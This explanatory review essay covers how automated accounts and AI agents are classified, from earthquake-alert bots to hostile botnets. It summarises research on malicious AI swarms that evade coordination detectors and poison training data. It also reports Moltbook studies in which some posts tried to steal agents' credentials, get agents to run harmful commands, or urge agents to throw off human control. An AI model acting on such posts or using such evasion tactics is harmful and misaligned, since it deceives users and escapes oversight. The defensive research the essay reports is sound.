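# Automated accounts that spread accurate information, and how AI agents should be classified

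## Automated accounts, AI agents and the purpose of classifying them

A bot, or automated account, is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. Bots are nearly as old as social media platforms. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traced one on Reddit to December 2005, six months after the site opened. Bots post weather reports and sports scores, answer customers, moderate forums, sell things, pad out follower counts and push political messages. A growing number write their posts with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers, platforms and legislators sort these accounts into classes, and how they define "bot" affects which accounts a platform removes and which a study counts.

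Existing classifications fit some automated accounts better than others. @LastQuake, which the European–Mediterranean Seismological Centre has run on Twitter (now X) since 2012, reports earthquakes within minutes. A network of bots reposts whatever one political candidate writes. An AI agent reads a misleading post on X and drafts a Community Note, a short note that X displays when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful; agents now write a large share of these notes. All three are automated, but many classifications have a well-developed category only for the candidate's network. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten et al., 2017) reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and found that 52 used the word "malicious" and 20 used "benign". The literature had many terms for harmful bots and their tactics, such as sybils (fake identities), astroturfing (a campaign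 disguised as a grassroots movement) and smoke screening (posts that use a topic's hashtag to distract from it), but it had only the label "benign" and a handful of examples for helpful bots, most of them news feeds.

### The basic terms

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot by automation alone because that criterion is objective, whereas judgements about intent or how human an account seems are more subjective. An account's operator is the person or organisation that runs it.

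A social bot is a bot that interacts with people on a platform, though some authors reserve the term for accounts that pass as human. Boshmaf and colleagues, in a 2013 definition quoted by Stieglitz and colleagues, described software that controls "an adversary-owned or hijacked account", which rules out helpful social bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, link the different meanings to spelling. Security researchers used "socialbot" to mean an attacker, while social scientists used "social bot" more broadly.

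Stieglitz and colleagues proposed classifying bots separately by how closely they imitate humans and by whether their operators' intent is malicious, neutral or benign. They class joke bots as neutral. "Benign" is also used more broadly for any account that isn't run to do harm, including joke bots. "Pro-social" is narrower and describes an account whose operator built it to benefit other people.

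A cyborg is either a person who automates some of their posts or a bot that a person supervises. @LastQuake is a cyborg because staff answer questions by hand between its automatic alerts.

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions with limited human direction, and today it usually runs on a large language model. Bots and agents overlap only partly. A script that posts the temperature every hour is a bot but hardly an agent, and an agent that books flights may never use a social platform.

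The typical automated account of 2016 followed rules its operator had written in advance. A keyword or a schedule triggered it to repost something or reply with stock text. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) describes bots in the 2016 US presidential election in roughly these terms and contrasts them with language-model bots that imitate human conversation and posting habits. Given a goal, an AI agent in 2026 can read a post, decide whether to respond, look up sources, write new text and choose its next step based on the results. The change was gradual. Bots running on GPT-2, an early language model, were already conversing with one another on Reddit in 2020, and the busiest bot on Reddit is still AutoModerator, which applies rules that moderators set.

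For classification, AI agents differ from scripted bots in how predictable they are. Anyone who had read a 2016 bot's script knew more or less what it would post. An agent's instructions don't specify its individual posts, so an operator with good intentions can run an agent that gets things wrong, and checking last week's posts is less useful for predicting next week's.

### Four things an account can do with accurate information

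An account can publish accurate information, amplify it, use it to correct a falsehood, or confirm a true claim that people doubt. Three of the examples come from @LastQuake.

Publishing adds new information to the platform. When people feel a tremor, they rush to the seismological centre's websites and app, and its software detects the earthquake from the surge in traffic. *A social bot in support of crisis communication* (2023) reports a delay of 12 to 120 seconds for such detections. After one widely felt earthquake in Jakarta, the first location based on seismic data took 537 seconds. The bot's early post drew about 2 million views and 7,000 reposts.

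Amplification makes existing content spread further or faster. For example, some bots share research articles on social networks, and *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) lists these bots among the valuable kinds of automation. They add no claims of their own, and mechanically they do the same job as the bots that repost the candidate.

After damaging earthquakes, people reliably claim they can predict the next one, which nobody can do. *Prebunking earthquake predictions on social media* (Fallou, Bossu and Cheny, 2024) describes how the centre automated its response to these claims. When an earthquake reaches magnitude 4.5 and people feel strong shaking, @LastQuake adds a warning about false predictions to its thread. It chooses from five types of message so that the threads are not identical when there are several aftershocks. The method is called "prebunking" because the warning often appears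 before there is a false claim to correct.

Confirmation is the least familiar of the four. In 2018 a long series of earthquakes shook Mayotte, a French island near Madagascar, where seismic coverage was poor. The centre's system treated any detection without seismic data after 15 minutes as a false alarm and deleted it from the app and website, even when many residents had reported shaking. Residents saw official entries disappear for earthquakes they had felt, and rumours and conspiracy theories followed. The centre changed the rule, and @LastQuake now confirms an earthquake by posting a map of residents' reports as soon as those reports are consistent with one another, even without seismic data.

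These uses require different knowledge. A publishing bot may need only a dependable feed, but a correcting bot must identify false claims, and a confirming bot must recognise when doubt is misplaced, which the Mayotte system failed to do. Evidence about one use also transfers poorly to another. The best-known study of true and false news on Twitter found that bots sped up the spread of both about equally. Because it measured how stories spread, it is evidence about amplification but doesn't show whether a bot can correct anyone's mistake.

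### Four meanings of "adversarial"

In the strict sense, an account is adversarial if its operator's purpose is to act against the interests of the platform or its users, for example by deceiving, defrauding or manipulating them. Writers also apply the word, or a near-synonym such as "malicious", to an account's behaviour (a false identity, hidden coordination), its content (falsehoods, abuse, links to malware) and its effect (people misled, a debate distorted). Work on disinformation makes similar distinctions. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, and a framework from the Carnegie Endowment (2020) adds degree and effect.

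A single case can look harmful by some of the four and harmless by others. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company with links to the Kremlin, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll* (Yin, Roscher and colleagues, 2018) identified 27 highly automated ones that posed as local news outlets and produced 80 per cent of the local news the agency posted. Their behaviour was deceptive, but their content was mostly ordinary local journalism. WHYY's *Russian influence campaign sought to exploit Americans’ trust in local news* reports that accounts of this kind apparently never spread misinformation, and that one posted only local headlines for years and had some 19,000 followers by July 2016. The measurable effect was slight, since few users engaged with the 27 accounts and the states they covered most, Kansas, California and Missouri, were not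 swing states.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to establish. Yin and colleagues suggest that accounts which shared only reliable news may have been "sleepers", building a reputation for later use, or that the agency hoped to polarise readers with carefully chosen true stories. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences. A classifier based on content would group these accounts with honest news bots, while one based on behaviour would group them with fake accounts.

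The same combination has occurred with language models. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who posed as Americans and posted AI-written comments against data centres next to links to legitimate news stories. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) adds that the effort does not appear to have worked. In the Mayotte case, by contrast, the operator was honest but the effect was harmful.

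### What the classes are for

Sun and colleagues distinguish a typology, which a researcher reasons out in advance, from a taxonomy, which a researcher derives from data. Most writers use "taxonomy" for both, but a typology can miss a class because its author did not think of it, while a taxonomy can miss one because the data contain too few examples. Sun and colleagues grouped 3,389 Reddit bots into 18 types, starting from lists on which users vote "good bot" or "bad bot". They acknowledge that covert hostile bots tend to delete their accounts before collecting the ten votes needed to qualify. Their results therefore cover mostly helpful bots, which are underrepresented in much research on Twitter.

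Detection is the most technical use of classification. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes how Botometer, a Twitter tool from Indiana University, gives an account a bot score. The tool fetches the account's 200 most recent posts and the posts that mention it. From these it computes more than 1,000 numerical features, such as the age of the account, the intervals between posts, the share of verbs and the shape of the network of contacts. It then applies a random forest, which is a large collection of decision rules learned from accounts already labelled human or bot. Each rule uses a few of the features to classify the account as one or the other, and the results together produce a score between 0 and 1. The fourth version of Botometer trains a separate forest for each kind of bot and combines their results.

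A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the account is a bot. That probability also depends on how common bots are, as *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) explains with Bayes' rule:

P(bot | score) = P(score | bot) × P(bot) / P(score)

Suppose one account in ten is a bot, and 70 per cent of bots and 10 per cent of humans score above some threshold. Among 1,000 accounts, 70 bots and 90 humans would score above it, so an account above the threshold is more likely to be human. Researchers still have to choose a threshold, and their choices vary. On the five-point version of the scale, *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) reports thresholds from 2.5 to 4 in earlier studies.

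None of these steps uses an account's purpose. Purpose may affect the result, but only through the training examples, which are heavily skewed toward spam bots. Of the roughly 37,600 bots in Botometer's training sets, 17,882 come from a single collection of spam bots and 698 from a collection of bots that declare themselves. A detector with no class for helpful automation can still correctly flag an earthquake account as automated, but someone may then mistake the high score for a sign of bad intent.

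X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026 as part of a drive against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The next month it launched an API for businesses to run their own chatbots, as Hutchinson reported in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (2026). X evidently has a class of permitted automated accounts, and whether an account belongs to it determines whether the account survives a purge. Reddit marks permitted bots with an "App" label, Social Media Today reports. The label tells readers that an account is automated, but not whether it is accurate.

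Rules can also target accounts' behaviour rather than their content. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 bots, about 200 of which were posting about AI and energy policy. X called the underlying debate legitimate and suspended accounts for breaking its authenticity policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that genuine data support many of the concerns those accounts raised.

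Loose definitions do more damage in law, because a statute applies to everything that fits its wording. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that reports often attribute more than half of web traffic to bots, but most of these are crawlers that index pages for search engines and don't communicate with people. A legislator who mistakes that figure for a count of propaganda accounts is legislating about the wrong thing. A ban on "bots" with no separate class for public-service accounts would also cover earthquake alerts, unless legislators wrote an exemption.

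In research, grouping accounts only by whether they are automated can produce misleading averages. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) sorts accounts at a protest into human, bot and unknown, and counts an account as a bot only when Botometer and at least one other model agree. This is a careful test of automation, but activists also use bots to recruit volunteers for protests, and the scheme puts recruiting bots and disruptive bots in the same group. If the two kinds have opposite effects, the estimate for "bots" won't accurately describe either.

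Designers of multi-agent systems, in which several agents, human or artificial, act and affect one another, must decide how each agent treats messages from the others. An agent that can only class unfamiliar automated senders as adversaries will reject correct warnings along with fraudulent messages, while an agent with no such class will accept the fraudulent messages too. Wikipedia has had a mix of bots for years, and a model that treated them all as attackers would leave out those that undo vandalism. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research that found the diversity of these bots to be key to the site's resilience.

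## The view that automated accounts should be treated as adversaries

Much of the case for treating automated accounts as adversaries comes from computer security, where researchers ask what an attacker could do to a system and how to stop it. The definition that limits social bots to accounts an adversary owns or has hijacked comes from a paper in this field, *Design and analysis of a social botnet* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2013). *The Rise of Social Botnets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also includes malicious intent in its definition.

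The experiment behind the 2013 definition helps explain it. In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues described running 102 bots with human-looking profiles on Facebook for eight weeks. The bots sent 8,570 connection requests. People accepted up to 80 per cent of them, and were less careful when they shared a friend with the bot. Each bot collected an average of 175 pieces of non-public information a day. Facebook's defences blocked only a fifth of the accounts, and only because users had reported them as spam. The researchers saw no sign that Facebook had noticed an organised campaign.

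The adversarial view is about how a platform should treat an automated account when it doesn't know the operator's purpose. Someone can hold this view without believing that every bot is hostile.

### Why defenders assume a capable opponent

In *Security Considerations Guidelines*, a guide for engineers who design internet protocols, Rescorla and Korver (2003) define a threat model as a description of what designers assume an attacker can do to a resource. Their model of the internet assumes that the attacker controls almost the whole channel between two computers, but not the computers themselves. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* notes that they deliberately left some threats out of scope. Protecting a conversation when the attacker already controls one of the computers is extraordinarily difficult, so they asked designers only to limit the damage.

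Few real attackers control nearly the whole channel, but designers assume an attacker who does because a protocol that withstands that attacker also withstands weaker ones. A comparable model for a social platform would assume an operator who can open many accounts, write convincing posts, study the platform's detector and change tactics to avoid it.

Bot operators have adapted in this way. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, a review written before the 2020 US election, describes three waves of bots. Until about 2011, most bots had few connections and showed clear signs of automation. The next wave had more connections and no longer repeated the same messages, and researchers built a classifier that caught them. That classifier failed on a third wave, which spread from 2016. Platforms removed 60 per cent of the older bots but only 5 per cent of the newer ones, and tech-savvy volunteers recognised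 91 per cent of the older bots and 24 per cent of the newer ones.

The review calls bot detection "intrinsically adversarial" because bots change over time and their operators try to fool the classifier. Most machine-learning methods assume that neither happens. The review recommends testing detectors against simulations of bots that no operator has built yet, since defenders who wait for a new kind of bot to appear always respond late.

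### The argument for presuming hostility

Automation makes influence cheap. In 2011, according to Boshmaf and colleagues, bots sold on the black market for up to $29 each, and companies charged $1 to solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Fake followers cost as little as $12 per thousand. Boshmaf and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2013 that large-scale infiltration, though possibly profitable, was not particularly attractive as a stand-alone business. This offers some reassurance about operators who want money, but a government or political party that wants influence can run a campaign at a loss.

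Cheap accounts also let one operator look like many people. Readers reasonably treat the number of people who hold an opinion as evidence for it, but a hundred accounts run by one operator aren't independent and provide no more evidence than one. Even if every post is accurate, the impression of widespread agreement is false, so a platform can't clear the accounts by checking their posts one at a time.

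Hostile operators also imitate harmless accounts, so a clean record is weak evidence of good intentions. *Key Challenges in Defending Against Malicious Socialbots* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2012) warned of bots that build trust over time before they try to extract information or sway opinions. The Russian accounts that posted ordinary local news would fit this pattern if they were sleepers. If a platform exempted every account that looked like a news feed, hostile operators would imitate news feeds.

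Imitation is mainly a reason to distrust accounts whose operators are hidden. According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, most benign bots don't try to pass as human and are easy to detect. A platform that can confirm who runs @LastQuake has far better evidence of the account's purpose than its posting history provides.

Finally, missing an attack may cost more than removing a useful account. Let p be the probability that an account is hostile, M the cost of leaving a hostile account in place and R the cost of removing a useful one. If removal is the only option, it has the lower expected cost when

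p × M > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (R + M).

If a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the platform should remove any account with more than a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. About nine in ten of the accounts it removes just above that threshold would be harmless.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because the conclusion depends on M and R and the security papers don't estimate either. The harm from a missed attack is disputed. Shao and colleagues found that bots helped low-credibility articles spread early on, but *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* reports that researchers disagree about whether bots matter much to disinformation. The harm from a wrongful removal varies widely, from the nuisance of losing a joke bot to the possible danger of losing an earthquake alert, so it is hard to justify one threshold for all automated accounts. Platforms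 can also reduce the harm from mistakes by using milder measures, such as labelling an account or limiting how often it posts.

### Malicious AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; cited in later work as 2026) extends the security argument to AI agents. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and the researcher Filippo Menczer, who helped develop Botometer. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

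They describe five advances over earlier botnets:

- Agents can coordinate among themselves and check in with a central controller only now and then, which leaves investigators fewer commands to trace.
- They can map a social network, find receptive communities and tailor their appeals to each.
- They can write varied posts at irregular times, which defeats detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.
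- They may be able to run millions of small experiments on wording and keep whatever works.
- They can stay in a community for long periods and gradually change how its members talk.

Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which relied on human labour, as their point of comparison. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can overcome the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. That may be so, but cheaper writing alone wouldn't have widened the agency's audience. Much of their case therefore depends on agents becoming good at finding and joining communities, which is harder than producing text.

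The harm they describe in most detail is "synthetic consensus", in which agents posing as unrelated people in different communities create the appearance of majority agreement. This can sway people, who adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, and it can undermine the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on people judging independently. They also expect swarms to harass politicians and journalists, deepen divisions by telling each community a different story, and spread doubt about courts and elections until emergency measures seem acceptable. As people lose trust in what they read, some may retreat to private groups, while those who remain may pay more attention to celebrities and other familiar names.

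Swarms could also fill the web with false material so that future language models learn from it, a predicted harm that has already begun to appear. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, which suggests that the articles are meant for the crawlers that collect training data.

Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims" and write that the swarms' ultimate impact "is not predetermined". It depends on whether platforms continue to reward engagement over authenticity, and could shrink as people grow more sceptical of unverified posts. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale yet. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first. People would supply local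 knowledge and strategy, while the models would supply volume, translation and variations on a message.

Most of the defences in the 2025 paper target coordination and false identity, so that platforms don't have to decide what is true. Platforms would scan continuously for statistically unlikely coordination and submit to public audits. Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. Researchers would test detectors on simulated swarms, and an international "AI Influence Observatory" would pool evidence. The paper also proposes stronger proof of who is behind an account, including ways for verified people to post anonymously, and rules that stop platforms and sellers of fake engagement from profiting. The paper acknowledges that genuine grassroots campaigns can also post in sudden bursts, so coordination detectors will sometimes flag real people.

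The paper also leaves some room for clearly labelled defensive agents, which could spread accurate information and warn communities targeted by a campaign. It describes this as perhaps the most dangerous of its proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. It calls for independent oversight and would allow the agents to intervene only against verified manipulation.

They also explain why helpful swarms might not cancel out hostile ones. Platforms often reward outrage, fear and group loyalty, and an honest operator can't use deception or impersonation to compete. Even if helpful agents are at a disadvantage, that is no reason to class them as hostile.

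### Evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026. People configure the agents, typically by writing files that define their personalities and posting rules. The site gave researchers an early look at a large population of lightly moderated agents.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts over seventeen days. A language model first separated the benign posts from the rest, then sorted the rest by type of harm. It classed 81.72 per cent of the posts as benign and 18.28 per cent as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

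| Class | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic (open hostility) | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative (covert pressure) | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious (scams, theft, harmful instructions) | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, type not assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

About 70 per cent of the harmful posts are in the manipulative class, which is also the least reliable. When experts reviewed a sample of about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this class, and 10a Labs warn that it may include too much. The malicious class is better supported, because a security specialist reviewed the posts the model had flagged. It includes attempts to steal credentials and to persuade agents to run harmful commands, often within ordinary technical discussions. The study measured how many such posts agents could encounter, but not how many agents acted on them.

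The share of posts that are harmful is also a poor guide to the share of agents that are hostile. Two spam campaigns, probably run by one person, produced 7,179 posts on a single day, 4,999 of them in one minute. If the classifier flagged all of these posts, they made up about 17 per cent of the harmful total. *Form Without Function* (2026) found a similar concentration in a larger collection of posts and comments, where ten accounts produced 20.5 per cent of the harmful material. It estimated that 27.6 per cent of the collection was harmful, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites another study that put the harmful share at 27 per cent of 44,000 posts. These two figures and the 18 per cent figure come from different samples and classifiers, so the difference doesn't show that Moltbook became more dangerous.

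*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days, covering 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. The study searched for attacks by matching text patterns, and reports that adversarial posts received six times the engagement of normal ones, measured by average vote score (309.3 versus 51.3). The gap was much smaller for comments (8.0 versus 3.8).

The sixfold difference in average scores is weak evidence that agents on Moltbook prefer adversarial posts, because a few posts could account for most of it. The four highest-scoring posts, all of which urged agents to throw off human control or otherwise tried to manipulate them, scored between about 586,000 and 731,000. In a group of 10,000 posts, a single score of 700,000 raises the average by 70 points. Each of the four scores is also more than twenty times the number of agents in the data, so accounts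 outside the data may have voted, or some accounts may have voted many times. One post that the researchers describe explained a flaw in the voting system that could be used to inflate scores.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 7.5 per cent of responses to attacks warned others or reported the post, 4.9 per cent complied, and 17 per cent discussed the post as philosophy. They also found that 13.7 per cent of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or matching names. In the largest case, the same message appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. This supports the security researchers' point that one operator can look like many. However, pattern matching can miss attacks and flag innocent posts, and similar names don't prove a shared operator.

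Both studies have trouble establishing whether people or AI agents were acting. People could post through agent accounts, and 10a Labs cite an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence. A defender of the adversarial view can reasonably reply that a harmful instruction is dangerous whoever wrote it. But the uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how AI agents behave when left alone.

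### A defensive classification is not a census

The adversarial view leaves out helpful automation, but that isn't a flaw in a threat model. A classification built for defence is meant to identify what must be stopped, and it can put everything else in a single class. Rescorla and Korver similarly left attackers taking over computers out of scope without denying that it happens. It would be a mistake to read such a classification as a complete list of the kinds of automated accounts that exist.

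*When Agents Talk* shows how uneven such a classification can be. It divides 3,378 malicious posts into 74 classes and puts all 186,891 benign posts in one, defined as normal discussion without risk or attacks. This is sensible for a security team, but the classes don't show how many agents corrected an error or answered a question. The study also sorts the most-discussed posts into 98 topics, though a topic such as "supply chain security" can include both warnings about malicious software and attempts to spread it.

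Estimates of how many bots exist can lead to the same mistake. The share of accounts that are automated is at most an upper limit on the share that are automated and hostile. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* cites an estimate that bots made up about 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts in 2017, and presents it as a worrying measure of a "social bot pandemic", but it also states that people use social bots for beneficial purposes.

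The number of papers on malicious bots can mislead readers about how common those bots are. If benign bots are easy to detect, detection researchers have little reason to study them, even if there are many. "Malicious" appears more often than "benign" in the papers that Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed, but this reflects what researchers found worth investigating and is weak evidence of how many bots of each kind were online.

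In 2011, Boshmaf and colleagues distinguished their socialbots, which hid their automation, from "self-declared bots" such as those that post weather forecasts. Their work supports strong defences against hidden bots run by an adversary. A platform that applies their definition to every automated account also treats the weather bot as an attacker, which their experiment does not support.

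## The view that helpful accounts need a class of their own

Other researchers want helpful bots, such as the weather bot, to have their own class. They accept that hostile bots exist, but argue that if the only class is for attackers, people can't count helpful bots, study them or write rules that protect them. Their proposals differ mainly in the criteria for calling a bot helpful.

### A class that researchers knew about but seldom studied

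The distinction between benign and malicious bots is more than a decade old. In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), Ferrara, Varol and colleagues wrote that "many bots are benign", then turned to the dangers of harmful bots and ways to detect them. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (2016), a study of bots that tweeted about the Syrian civil war, holds that a botnet's activity can be good or bad, depending on the social context and what the bots do.

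The class was already known by 2017, since about a fifth of the papers that Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed used the word "benign". But the reviewers found a lack of research on it, especially on helpful or neutral bots that behave like people. They left open whether such bots were rare or researchers were less interested in harmless bots.

Researchers have continued to neglect helpful bots. Cresci and colleagues write that "there even exist social bots with no malicious intent", apparently expecting this to surprise readers. *Social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2025), a book chapter on detection, concentrates on malicious bots. *BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026) simulates useful bots that counter conspiracy theories, and describes the effects of such bots as "not well explored".

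### Sorting by intent and imitation

Stieglitz and colleagues combined their two scales, intent and imitation of humans, into a grid of six cells. They found examples in the literature for all six.

| Imitation of humans | Malicious | Neutral | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Astroturfing bots; bots that infiltrate an organisation; "doppelgänger" bots that copy a real user's account | Joke bots | Chat bots that answer customers' questions |
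| Low or none | Spam bots; "pay bots" that copy content and earn money from links | Nonsense bots | News bots; earthquake-warning bots; bots that recruit volunteers; bots that undo vandalism on Wikipedia |

The grid shows that imitating people and being malicious don't always go together. A spam bot that posts the same link forty times is malicious even though it fools nobody, and a chat bot can hold a fluent conversation without doing harm.

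The cell for benign bots that closely imitate humans has only one entry. A recent candidate for a second is CommentRobot, a language-model bot that the Chinese platform Weibo runs to comment on users' posts. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2026), in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, found that posts with a comment from the bot received more likes and comments. The bot could be classed as benign or merely neutral, since the extra activity may please users but also serves Weibo's business.

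The imitation scale also combines writing like a person with pretending to be one. Stieglitz and colleagues describe bots in the top row as pretending to be human, but they also put joke bots there and note that their profiles often identify them as bots. A bot that writes like a person but is openly labeled as a bot doesn't deceive anyone about what it is. The difference matters more now that language models let almost any operator produce human-sounding text.

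### A study that looked for benign bots

Oentaryo, Murdopo and colleagues (2016), in *On Profiling Bots in Social Media*, objected that earlier studies had focused on malicious bots and assumed that platforms should remove them. They started from popular Twitter users in Singapore and followed their connections to 159,724 accounts, collecting tweets from January to April 2014. Among the accounts that had tweeted at least 15 times in April, they identified 589 bots by hand, and four volunteers sorted accounts using these definitions:

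- Broadcast bots (171 accounts) send information, such as links to news or blogs, to a general audience. Organisations often run them.
- Consumption bots (313) gather content or provide updates, such as horoscopes and weather reports, for someone's personal use.
- Spam bots (105) post malicious content or aggressively promote irrelevant content.

About 82 per cent of the bots were therefore broadcast or consumption bots. This figure is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole. Oentaryo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unpopular spam bots by starting from popular users, and that their definition of spam was strict, since most of an account's posts had to be malicious or irrelevant. Even so, the study shows how different the mix of bots looks when researchers count benign bots as well as attackers.

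They then trained a classifier to recognise the three types and humans. Timing was among the most useful clues, because broadcast bots tweeted at particular times and spam bots posted at random hours. The researchers ran the classifier on the unlabelled accounts and checked the 50 it was most confident about in each class. The classifier was right about 48 consumption bots and 38 broadcast bots, but only 23 spam bots. The small number of spam bots in the training data probably explains much of this gap.

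Oentaryo and colleagues also propose different responses to the three classes. Twitter could offer paid promotion to a job agency's broadcast bot, recommend content to someone who uses a consumption bot, and demote or hide a spam bot's posts. A platform that treats every bot as an attacker would have no reason to consider the first two responses.

However, the classes describe what a bot does, and the researchers largely assume that broadcasting is benign. The Russian accounts that posed as local news outlets would probably count as broadcast bots. A horoscope bot is benign, but its posts aren't accurate. The spam class also includes harmless content promoted too aggressively, so it covers more than malicious activity.

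### Six activities and the problem of examples

McBride, Gold and Stricklin (2020) took a different approach in *Social Media Bots*, a report for the Center for Naval Analyses, a US defence research organisation. They wanted to know how US special operations forces might use or face bots. They listed six things bots can do to an online conversation, setting aside operators' long-term goals and the content of posts, and looked for pro-social, neutral and malicious examples of each.

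| Activity | Pro-social example | Neutral example | Malicious example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing: posting its own content | @ParityBOT, which posts encouragement when it detects abuse of women in politics | @softlandscapes, which posts computer-generated landscapes | A botnet that reported a fictitious explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant |
| Amplifying: extending the reach of a message or user | None | Devumi, a company that sold fake followers | Bots that boosted climate-change denial |
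| Distorting: changing the balance of a conversation | None | None | Bots that cast doubt on reports of Saudi involvement in the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi |
| Hijacking: taking over a hashtag | Users who turned the hateful #LGBTfacts into a joke | None | Islamic State supporters who used Egyptian protesters' hashtags |
| Flooding: burying a conversation or account | Fans of Korean pop who filled #whitelivesmatter with videos | None | Bots that buried Mexican protesters' hashtags |
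| Fracturing: splitting a conversation | None | None | Russian bots that promoted misspellings of #FamiliesBelongTogether |

Only distributing has all three kinds of example. McBride and colleagues also say there was no sign of bots in the pro-social cases of hijacking and flooding, which they included because bots could have done the same. This leaves @ParityBOT as the only pro-social bot in the table. The lack of a pro-social example under amplifying is surprising, because reposting a health agency's advice is an obvious use for a bot. The report itself suggests that special forces could work with an embassy to openly amplify a public health campaign.

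McBride and colleagues admit that their labels are "judgment calls". One of their examples is @OEFTracker, a bot that answered the question "Is the US still at war in Afghanistan?" by tweeting "Yes" once a day. The tweet was accurate, but they point out that readers could see it as a neutral statement of fact, a pro-social reminder that troops were fighting terrorism, or a malicious attempt to undermine the government.

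Some of their labels are open to dispute. They class Devumi as neutral, although it supplied more than 200 million fake followers, and they note that botnets for hire often use identities stolen from real people. Devumi's bots would be adversarial under a definition that includes deceiving users. The pop fans and the Mexican bots both buried a hashtag under irrelevant posts, so the different labels reflect a judgement about whose conversation deserved protection. For one of the Mexican cases, the report acknowledges that it took a news article's account of the protesters' aims at face value.

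### Ng and Carley's fifteen personas

The most detailed proposal comes from Ng and Carley (2025), in *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots*. They surveyed research on what bots do and derived fifteen "personas", seven based mainly on behaviour and eight mainly on content. For each persona, they give rules that a program could apply to an account's profile, posts and interactions. They argue that every persona has a good and a bad use.

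| Persona | Identifying rule | Example of good use | Example of bad use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Many emotional and persuasive cues; excessive replies | Persuading people to accept vaccination | Persuading people to reject it |
| Amplifier | Excessive sharing of posts | Spreading government news in a crisis | Spreading misinformation |
| Cyborg | Bot score that often crosses the line between bot and human | Reducing social media managers' workload | Starting activism |
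| Bridging | Tags people from different groups or links separate clusters | Combining information from several political parties | Political manipulation across groups |
| Repeater | Frequent posts with similar text | Promoting a product | Spam |
| Self-declared | The word "bot" in the name or description | Useful and creative bots | None listed |
| Synchronised | Acts in step with many other bots | Sharing news through regional accounts | Influence campaigns |
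| Chaos | Above-average use of manipulation tactics | Organising earthquake reports | Sowing discord |
| Announcer | Posts at regular intervals or from templates | Earthquake alerts | Propaganda |
| Content generation | Mostly original posts | Warnings of natural disasters | Harmful racial content |
| Information correction | Negation and references to fact-checking sites | Preventing vandalism on Wikipedia | "Correcting" true statements into false ones |
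| Genre-specific | Most posts on one topic | Building a brand | Recruiting extremists |
| Conversational | Above-average reading difficulty; varied topics | Emotional support | Racist conversation |
| Engagement generation | Strong emotional cues | Humour | Making disinformation accounts look popular |
| News | "News" in the profile; mostly headlines | Publishing news | Spreading fake news |

Ng and Carley tried the rules on 1,076,734 tweets about vaccines, posted by 580,135 users in the first week of December 2020. They give examples of accounts that matched each persona, but leave developing robust rules to future work. Some of the current rules are loose. Any account with "bot" in its name counts as self-declared, and rules that look for above-average values will find matches in almost any collection of accounts.

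Under Ng and Carley's scheme, an account can have several personas at once. The Australian broadcaster 7News has regional accounts, such as @7NewsBrisbane, that repost stories from @7News at the same time, so they are both news bots and synchronised bots. A detector that treated coordination as a sign of hostility might flag them. Under the scheme, coordination is one property of an account and doesn't determine whether it is harmful.

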